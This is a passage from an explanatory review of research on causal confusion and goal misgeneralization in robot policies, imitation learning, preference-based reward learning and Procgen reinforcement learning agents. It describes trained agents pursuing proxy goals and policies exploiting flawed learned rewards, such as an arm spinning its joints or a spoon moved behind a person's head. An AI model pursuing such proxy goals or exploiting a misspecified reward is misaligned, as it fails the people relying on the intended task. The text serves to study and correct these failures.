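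They explain its effect using u, the factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v, the factors that should not, such as the viewpoint and the background. They measure the link between u and v as 2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)). H is *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. The link is 0 if u and v are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

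Suppose two sub-datasets of equal weight have no values of u or v in common, and u and v are independent within each. Xing and colleagues prove that the link between u and v is then 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v in both sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one task and one camera angle, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, each entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link is 1/3. The angle still identifies a scene's sub-dataset, but the policy needs the instruction to choose among that sub-dataset's four tasks.

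The paper also gives an upper bound on the link between task and camera angle. The bound falls to zero when the sub-datasets contain all the same tasks and angles, but the proof works only if each task and angle is as common in one sub-dataset as in the other. Suppose 99 percent of the demonstrations in the first sub-dataset use task 1 and 99 percent use the left camera, while in the second 99 percent use task 2 and 99 percent use the right camera. Both contain every task and angle, so the bound is 0, but the actual link is about 0.86. A few shared examples may therefore do little to break a correlation.

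### Simulated and real tests

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. The bowl could start in ten places. The training data paired one set of places with one range of camera angles, and another set with another range. The researchers swapped the pairings in the tests, and people scored each attempt from recordings. An attempt got 1 if the arm clearly did the task that went with the camera angle, 0.5 if the behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if the arm tried to follow the instruction.

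All three policies in this test relied less on the shortcut when each sub-dataset covered a wider range of angles or the two ranges were closer together. More starting places also helped, except for a policy that received no instructions and so had less information. Xing and colleagues chose settings around the point where the behaviour changed, so the results show the direction of the effect but not how much variety a real dataset needs.

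More variety could also reduce performance. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, so that each angle identified a single task, one policy's success in the swapped tests dropped to zero.

For a test on a real arm, the researchers took π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, and trained it further on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. The researchers then swapped the cameras. They also tried two remedies: adding demonstrations with a third object from both cameras, and using an image generator to show each demonstration from the other camera's position.

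| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| Third object added | 0 | 75% |
| Generated views added | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked better, although nobody had filmed either bag from the other side. Generated views are useful when a laboratory can't collect new demonstrations. In another test, Xing and colleagues digitally swapped a banana and a watermelon, placing each in the other's usual scene, which lowered the shortcut score on the real arm from 0.8 to about 0.25. Each test had only ten trials per condition, and the researchers did not try either kind of augmentation on the full collection of robot data.

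The error depends on the policy as well as the training data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the camera test with two tasks and more policies. When the camera angles differed most, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99 percent of the swapped tests and its successor, π0.5, in all of them. SmolVLA, a smaller policy trained on the same demonstrations, never attempted the wrong task. But it succeeded in only 10 percent of these tests, so most of its attempts look like capability failures.

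Gerigk and colleagues also changed the training method by adding a small classifier that predicts the task from the policy's visual features, and training those features to make the classifier fail. The features kept shifting, which made the instruction a more reliable guide to the task. After this training, π0 no longer attempted the wrong task, and its success in the swapped tests rose from 0 to 48 percent. The researchers could still identify the task from its visual features afterwards, so the policy had kept the information but stopped depending on it. With π0.5, the method worked in two training runs, but in a third the policy still attempted the wrong task about 90 percent of the time.

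### Reaching for the old place

These robots come closest to competently pursuing a wrong goal in an experiment from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The team took six policies that could pick up named objects in a simulator and swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five policies first closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 attempts, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 attempts and found the object in 42.

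In a second test, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object, to see whether the scene or the instruction determined where the policies went. Three policies usually went to the place that the scene's original task required, so they were relying on the scene. The other three, including π0 and π0.5, usually went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training, so they were using the instruction to select a remembered place.

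To find out whether π0.5 could locate the moved object, the researchers blocked connections inside the network. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the object in 29 of 200 attempts. When they stopped the image features from using the instruction, the number of successes fell to 0. When they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movements, it rose to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because both routes directed the robot to the same place.

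They then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second while the policy was running. On a larger set of tests, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 percent without retraining. At least some of the failures were therefore not due to a lack of skill, which is what Shah and colleagues' capability condition is about. With π0, neither block produced a single reach to the moved object, and its internal attention did not follow the object either, so the policy may have been unable to find it. The two policies behaved much alike but seem to have failed for different reasons.

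It is still unclear whether the old place is a goal for π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may draw the arm towards a familiar place, and vision may then only refine the movement near the gripper. That would be closer to a habit than a goal. Blocking the arm's usual path would help settle this.

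## Causal confusion in learning from demonstrations and preferences

The robot arms that reached for an object's old position had learned by copying demonstrations. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*. Designers record what an expert observed and did at each moment, then use supervised learning to train a network to predict the expert's action from the observation. Nobody has to write a reward, but because the network never acts during training, the data don't include the consequences of its own mistakes.

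*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to imitate drivers. Its camera images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for a while, so the light predicts the driver's next action at almost every moment. A network can get a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. This network fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the network has braked. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

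The first network had more information and drove worse. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

### How the past links the light to the brake

Their explanation uses a causal diagram. The previous situation and the previous action both have arrows to everything the camera sees now. Some of what the camera sees, such as a pedestrian, has an arrow to the expert's next action. The brake light has none. It still predicts that action, because both depend on the past:

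1. A pedestrian steps into the road and the driver brakes.
2. A moment later the brake light is on, and the pedestrian is still there.
3. The driver sees the pedestrian and keeps braking.

Held-out recordings come from the same driver, so the light predicts braking there too. This correlation breaks down once the network drives. If the network doesn't brake at the first step, the light stays off while the pedestrian is still in the road, a combination that is rare or absent in the recordings. The misleading correlation comes from the expert's habits here, whereas in policy confounding it comes from the agent's own.

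Somebody could show that the light is irrelevant by switching it on and off by hand and observing that the expert still brakes for pedestrians as before. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an imitator can predict the expert's response to all such interventions only if it has identified which inputs affect the expert.

Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs cause the expert's actions. A standard statistical test checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the past is known. The researchers tried it on MountainCar, a simple task of driving a car up a hill, after adding the previous action to the inputs. The two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of extra information about the expert's action, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.027. These amounts are all close to zero, so the test suggested that none of the three was a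 cause. It failed because the car's past and the game's physics exactly determine its present state, which therefore adds almost no information.

### Experiments with the previous action

De Haan and colleagues measured the problem in MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert on each task by reinforcement learning and recorded its behavior, then trained identical networks on two versions of the recordings. The *confounded* version included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a small symbol on the screen. The other version replaced the number with random noise or, in the Atari games, used the ordinary images without the symbol.

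All the policies predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. Policies trained without the previous action as an input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action earned less reward even though it had the lower *validation loss* (prediction error on held-out demonstrations).

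The two versions differed only in whether they showed the previous action, so these experiments are good evidence that the extra input caused the harm. But the researchers had added that input themselves. For a more natural case, they reproduce results from Wang, Devin and colleagues' *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave only one of them the car's recent path.

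| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Again, the policy that better predicted the expert's actions drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The evidence seems weaker than that, partly because the results varied widely (the collision figure for the policy with history is 6.49 ± 5.72). A car's past path also reveals more than just its previous action, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the history misled the policy.

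### Searching for the right inputs

If a policy has n inputs, each of which either affects the expert or doesn't, there are 2^n possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train one network to handle all of them and then search for the right set:

1. For every training example, draw a random *mask*, a list of n zeros and ones, and set the inputs marked zero to zero. The network also receives the mask, and learns to predict the expert's action from whatever inputs remain.
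2. Give each input a weight, starting at zero, that determines how likely the search is to keep it.
3. Draw a mask using these weights, let the network act with it for one episode, and record the total reward.
4. Refit the weights by linear regression on all the masks tried so far, so that inputs that went with high rewards become more likely.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the most probable mask.

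The regression makes the search practical because, with 30 inputs, it has only 30 weights and a constant to estimate, even though there are more than a billion possible masks.

A second version of the search uses an expert's advice instead of reward. The researchers let the network act under many masks, find the situations where its actions differ most from mask to mask, and ask the expert what to do there. They then score each mask by how well the network's actions under it match the expert's answers.

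Masking single pixels would not remove a symbol from an image, so for the Atari games the researchers first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, each meant to represent a separate aspect of the scene.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward found the true causes within tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains the imitator to behave like the expert, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. The search by expert advice also found the true causes in both tasks. DAgger, a widely used method that queries the expert about situations the imitator encounters, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

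In Pong and UpNDown, the search by reward did as well as a policy trained on compressed images without the symbol, and in Enduro it improved the confounded policy considerably. To check what the search had discarded in Pong, the researchers replaced the discarded numbers with random ones and rebuilt the image. The ball and paddles stayed the same and the symbol changed, so the search had found the incidental feature without anyone pointing it out.

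The method has several limits. Expert advice didn't help in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict reward. The search also needs inputs that separate the causes from everything else. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward after the search fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert advice. The version that uses trials was more successful, but it needs a reward and a safe place to try bad policies, which designers often lack when they choose to learn from demonstrations.

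Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use neither rewards nor expert queries, but they must be able to choose the state in which each demonstration starts. They vary the starting state at random and test which parts of it are statistically linked to each observation and to the expert's actions soon afterwards. If no part of the starting state is linked to both an observation and an action, they mask that observation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never masks an observation that influences the expert, although it may keep some that don't. One assumption is that the expert attends only to observations that reflect the true state of the system. The method also needs separated inputs, and they apply it to only two simple control tasks.

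### Copying the last action

According to Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, many reported cases of causal confusion occur because the imitator learns to repeat the expert's previous action. For example, an expert driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action predicts every action in this recording except the switch from the brake to the accelerator. On the road, the same policy never sets off. Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can easily infer past actions from its observations.

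The experiments used six simulated robots. The imitators saw the positions of the robot's joints at two successive moments, but not their speeds. An imitator can compare the positions to infer the speeds, which it needs to know, but it can also infer the previous action from them.

To measure copying, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The imitators were easier to predict than the experts on all six robots, and for Hopper the imitator's prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. The imitators that were most predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward.

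Removing the history from the imitators' input would not have solved this. On five of the six robots, imitators that saw only one time step earned less reward than those that saw two. The history contained both useful and misleading information, and the researchers wanted to remove only the misleading part.

Their remedy trains the policy's features to defeat an adversary, a second network, as Gerigk and colleagues did with π0. Here the adversary is trained to predict the previous action from those features. Erasing everything about the previous action would be harmful, because the right next action is often similar. The adversary therefore also receives the next action, so the training does not push the policy to discard information that the two actions share.

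In Hopper, this increased the imitator's error on held-out demonstrations more than tenfold but raised its reward from 293 to 683. The full method, which also limits how much information the features carry, raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The method was far less successful with the simulated humanoid, where the imitator's reward was 671 and the expert's was 4,963. The improvement was not significant when the imitator learned from images.

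These failures look like failures of capability rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal. A two-legged robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating its last movement and didn't bend in time, and some of the simulated cheetahs never started to move. Both failures show that the policy depends on its previous action, but it is hard to name a goal that staying still would achieve. The Atari results are also ambiguous, since de Haan and colleagues report mainly how much reward the confounded policies earned, and a low score could result from either aimless play or skilled pursuit of another goal. Cloned policies can fail in a more purposeful way, as the arms that reached for an object's old position did, but most of the evidence for causal confusion in cloning shows only that a policy depends on the wrong input, not that it pursues a wrong goal.

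### Telling the robot what matters

The incidental feature may also be a second object. In the main example in *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaches a robot to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot could learn to reach for the cup or for a spot beside the bowl.

Dai and colleagues use a linear model to show why the demonstrations don't determine which object the hand should follow. Suppose we measure how far each object is from its usual place. In the demonstrations the cup and the bowl always move together, so the two distances are equal. The rule "move the hand as far as the cup has moved" then fits perfectly, but so do the same rule for the bowl and "move the hand by the average of the two". In general, the fit stays the same if we add to the correct weights any combination that cancels out in the training data. If somebody later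 moves only the cup, by 20 cm, the bowl rule sends the hand to the cup's old place and the averaging rule sends it 10 cm short. The first error looks like the pursuit of a wrong goal and the second like clumsiness, but both come from the same ambiguity.

Their remedy is to have the teacher indicate which objects matter. The teacher sticks small markers on these objects before the demonstration and may also say things like "pick up the cup" during it. Software finds the marked and mentioned objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. The robot learns the task from these masked images, and the markers' recorded positions help train its visual features. Another network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions afterwards.

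In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block. In training, the block was on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with this method nearly always picked up the block from the middle of the table as well. Robots trained with the alternative methods succeeded there less than 20 percent of the time.

The researchers also asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each person taught for five minutes with markers and speech and five minutes without them. Explaining took time, so they gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech and eleven without. The researchers pooled the data and trained one policy for each kind of teaching, using about seven minutes of data for each. The policy trained with explanations succeeded in more than 77 percent of the tests, compared with about 40 percent for the ordinary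 cloned policy.

This supports the method as a way to teach robots, but is weaker evidence about causal confusion. The cloned policy failed to pick up the cup in 48 percent of the tests, although the cup always started in the same place. Clutter may have caused these failures, or the policy may have had too little data to learn a precise grasp. The test was also small, with nine situations and three training runs, and eight of the ten teachers had interacted with robots before.

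Eye tracking requires less work from the teacher, because people tend to look at what matters to them. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They turned the recordings into maps, brightest where the player was looking and fainter where the player had just looked or was about to look. They then trained each policy to imitate the player's actions while concentrating its visual activity in the bright areas. The finished policies do not need an eye tracker.

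They repeated the experiment on 15 games with the previous action shown on the screen as a symbol. In DemonAttack, ordinary cloning scored 734 points without the symbol and 263 with it, and training on gaze raised the score with the symbol to 437. On average across the games, training on gaze improved on ordinary cloning by 27.1 percent with the symbol and 13 percent without it. It therefore seems to do more than counter the symbol's effect, perhaps because it shows the policy where to look in general. In the driving simulator, the improvement was 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent in unfamiliar weather and light.

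Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume in their analysis that experts never look at irrelevant things, though they acknowledge that experts do get distracted. They also say that their method is not designed for the copycat problem. A gaze map can steer a policy away from a symbol in the corner, but the movement of the objects the player is watching can still reveal the previous action.

### Learning a reward from preferences

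Designers can also learn a reward from human judgments. People compare pairs of attempts at a task, and a network called a *reward model* learns to give the preferred attempt a higher total reward. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers attempt B to attempt A is e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the total reward for an attempt. If A gets 1 and B gets 3, the predicted probability is 88 percent. The designers then use reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximize the learned reward.

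Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used the known correct reward for each task to generate 52,326 error-free preferences and trained a reward model on them. They then compared a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the correct reward.

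| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward earned by the policy trained on it | Learned reward earned by the policy trained on the correct reward | Success of the first policy | Success of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

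The reward models ranked new attempts accurately, but the policies trained on them did badly. In each task, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the poor results weren't due to a failure of reinforcement learning.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Successful attempts in the training data had slightly faster joint movements on average, so the reward model learned to add a small reward for speed. The policy then moved the joints far faster than anything in the training data, until this small reward outweighed everything else.

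In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every training attempt. If positions in front of the mouth are positive and positions behind it are negative, rewarding lower numbers fits those attempts almost as well as rewarding numbers closer to zero. But rewarding lower numbers favours moving the spoon behind the person's head over feeding them, and the learned reward encouraged the robot to move it there.

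The spinning arm is not a case of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' test, because it scores highly on the reward used to train it. The policy was trained on a wrong reward. The generalization failure came one stage earlier, when the reward model learned the wrong rule from correct preferences.

Even so, these experiments are more informative about goals than the cloning experiments are. Researchers have to infer a cloned policy's goal, if it has one, from its behaviour. A learned reward is an explicit objective, so Tien and colleagues could calculate how it changed with joint speed. The incidental feature was part of the goal they had given the policy, and the policy pursued that goal competently. However, a reward model does not act by itself, and a policy trained on it could still learn a different goal that earns the same reward. The feeding error is also slightly different,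 because the position of the spoon does matter and the model had only learned the wrong relationship.

The researchers then varied the conditions to find out what makes such errors more likely:

- *Distractor features.* Removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching, and performance fell almost in a straight line as the researchers put them back. This did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was itself relevant.
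- *Noise.* The researchers simulated people who sometimes preferred the worse attempt and people who declined to compare two poor ones. The reward models' accuracy was as high as with perfect preferences, or higher, but the resulting policies were far worse.
- *Missing information.* When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 97 percent when the model could observe everything relevant. A policy trained on the correct reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

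The scratching task remained unsolved after the researchers gave the reward model more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and only relevant inputs. Performance improved sharply when they added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. Penalizing the policy for straying from the situations in the preference data made performance worse.

### Comparisons that separate the features

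When designers train language models on people's preferences between responses, length is a common incidental feature. People may prefer longer answers because they contain more, and a reward model may then score responses higher for length itself. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to prevent this by splitting the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts. They calculate the reward from the first part and train the second so that an adversary cannot predict preferences from it. They report that this makes the reward less sensitive to length and flattery. Designers don't have to list the incidental features in advance, but the training data must still make it possible to distinguish these features from quality.

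In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) change the data instead. They study *direct preference optimization*, which trains a language model on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original model was.

Theoretical work has found two ways for training on preference comparisons to pick up an incidental feature. The feature may differ on average between winning and losing responses, or it may be correlated with something that makes a response better. Both are properties of the source of the comparisons, so collecting more comparisons from that source does not remove the problem.

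Training on *ties* can reduce a model's reliance on an incidental feature. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in that feature, and the trainers label each response as the winner half the time. Suppose the model's implicit reward for one response is 2 points higher only because that response is longer. The average training loss on the tie is then 1.13. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the model gives both responses the same reward, so training pushes the model to stop rewarding length. In a simplified linear model, a tie puts no direct pressure on the features that matter, because they are the same in both responses.

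Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same reward. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest differences in reward. They tested this on a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, were also correlated with better hotels in training. The researchers reversed this correlation in the test. With 500 selected ties, the model was right 92.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 ties chosen at random. In a second task, where safe responses usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 percent.

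The researchers had built these tasks, so they knew which details to change and could make exact ties. This is harder with ordinary text, because a person who shortens an answer to create a tie may also remove something useful. Somebody also has to suspect the incidental feature before they can vary it.

A person can change a robot's surroundings to show which feature a correction is about. Suppose a robot carries things over a laptop and its owner pulls the arm away. The pull also moves the arm away from the cup beside the laptop, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be what the owner wanted. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the owner leave the robot's movement as it is and move the laptop instead. Since nothing else changes, the correction must be about the laptop.

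They compared the two kinds of correction in a virtual scene with a cup next to the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. When the corrections changed the robot's movement, all four models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the corrections moved the laptop, the one model that received each object's position relative to the robot's hand as an input learned something close to the correct rule. Two models that had to infer such relationships learned to avoid too large an area, and the fourth, an older design, could not connect the corrections to the laptop at all. A teaching signal that separates relevant features from incidental ones is therefore useful only if the model can represent the difference.

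Some preferences depend on a combination of features. A further test required the robot to avoid the laptop only when the robot was carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues added examples with a closed cup in which every position was equally acceptable. These examples serve much the same purpose as ties. The two models that had done worse with the laptop had almost no error for the closed cup. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop rather than the robot.

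## Reinforcement learning agents tested after the environment is changed

Training by reward, unlike behavioural cloning, exposes a policy to the results of its own mistakes, but the policy can still learn to depend on an incidental feature. To test for this, researchers train an agent with a correct reward and keep one feature of the environment fixed until the agent performs well. They then vary that feature, change as little else as possible, and observe what the agent does.

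To rule out a capability failure, researchers check that the agent still avoids obstacles or takes short routes. They also need to know how often an agent would reach the target by accident while heading somewhere else.

Langosco and colleagues ran most of their experiments in Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. They typically trained their agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The networks had no memory, so the agents chose each action using only the current picture on the screen.

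### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points when it touches a coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In the tests, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles and enemies well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

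An agent that ignores the coin may still collect it, because the coin often lies on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

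Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned nearly the same reward, averaged over ten training runs, whether the coin was visible or invisible. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated it as invisible. The coin may therefore have influenced their agent slightly, but the end of the level influenced it much more.

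The agent's jumping at the wall is less informative about its goal than the fact that it went past the coin. In training, the episode ended as soon as the agent reached the coin at the end of the level, so it had no experience of an episode continuing after it got there.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as "move right", partly because the agent kept going when they let it pass through the end wall. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, the agent would first have to learn to recognize coins, and it is unclear whether it meets Shah and colleagues' condition that it could achieve the intended goal with little further tuning.

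Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The agent still tended to do this after training with the cheese in various places near the corner.

The maze result is better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun result. A tendency to keep pressing the right arrow would explain much of what the CoinRun agent did, but the route to the corner is different in every maze and may require the agent to move away from the corner first.

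### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line appeared in random places, so its position could not serve as a proxy. In the tests, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in training showed the agent whether colour or shape mattered.

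*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about 20 percent of the time, so the agent often had no line to choose.

The flaw probably doesn't explain the whole result. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see and chooses at random if it sees both or neither. It would choose the gem about 65 percent of the time, well below 89 percent.

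Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, in which both objects were always visible and their colours matched exactly. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. The researchers tested all the agents on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. Because an agent heading for one object crossed the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, the researchers treated reaching an object first in 80 percent of the tests as a full preference for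 it.

Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but were just as skilful. When the researchers used a green line instead of a red one, many agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. Some agents seemed to have learned to seek a shape and others a colour.

The researchers' explanation is that the agents had learned to use different colour channels. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid sees only the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees both objects and may go to the line. An agent's apparent preference for a shape therefore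 depends on which colour channel it happened to learn to use. Shape may still play some part, because both objects are equally bright in the green grid.

To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. These choices accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how the agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour channels therefore explain much, but not all, of the behaviour. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned about shape as well.

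Another result remains unexplained. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem.

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and gave them 11 different choices between two objects. Agent-439 was the only highly skilful agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Each choice was tested in 1,000 mazes, so this preference is unlikely to be due to chance in the testing. But the estimate that such outliers occur about once in 500 seeds is based on single agents like this one, so the true rate for this preference could be as high as about 1 percent, or much lower than one in 500.

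Rare outcomes of this kind are easy to miss. If one seed in 512 produces an unusual goal, a team that trains 100 agents has an 82 percent chance of missing it. A company that trains one large model cannot tell from that model what other seeds would have produced. A finding about the goal of one trained network may not hold if it is retrained with a different seed. It is unclear how far these results apply to larger systems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that their maze may have been too uniform for the agents to learn anything more general than a colour channel.

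### More keys than chests

In the maze experiments, the proxy fitted the training data perfectly. Langosco and colleagues also wanted an example of a proxy that fitted only roughly, so they used a game in which the agent collects keys and opens chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

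The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. With the settings used here, the training algorithm reduces a reward's value by 0.1 percent for each step of delay, so a detour of 50 steps would lower the value of the last chest by about 5 percent. The agent occasionally lost much more because it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the screen displays in the top right corner.

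Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. In training, keys were useful only for opening chests, but the agent collected keys more often than it received the reward, and collecting them may have been easier to learn. The agent also tried to reach the displayed keys, which suggests that it was responding to anything that looked like a key. It already had those keys, so this was a mistake, but one consistent with a goal of collecting keys.

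Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found goal misgeneralization in simpler grid worlds, including one with keys and chests. They checked that the agents' low scores came from pursuing the proxy and not from incompetence.

### After the monsters are gone

The length of the training episodes can also influence what an agent learns. Shah and colleagues tested this in Monster Gridworld, a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point if a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

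Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, with monsters almost always around. An agent that always preferred shields to apples would therefore have done well in training, even though shields earned no reward. The researchers then tested these agents in episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, which made shields useless. The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

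Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. Since the game and the type of network were the same, this is good evidence that the short episodes caused the failure. The researchers trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested each of the remaining eight in 100 episodes.

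The agents trained on short episodes failed only partially, because they did not prefer shields as strongly as they could have. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters. An agent's goal can therefore be a mixture of the intended goal and a proxy.

In this test the researchers only let the agent run for longer, without moving or recolouring anything, and the agent's own success removed the monsters. In another experiment, Tree Gridworld, an agent's growing skill changed its environment during training. The agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. On a grid with room for ten trees, the chance of a new tree at each step was about 29 percent with nine trees left, 9 percent with one tree left, and one in a million with none.

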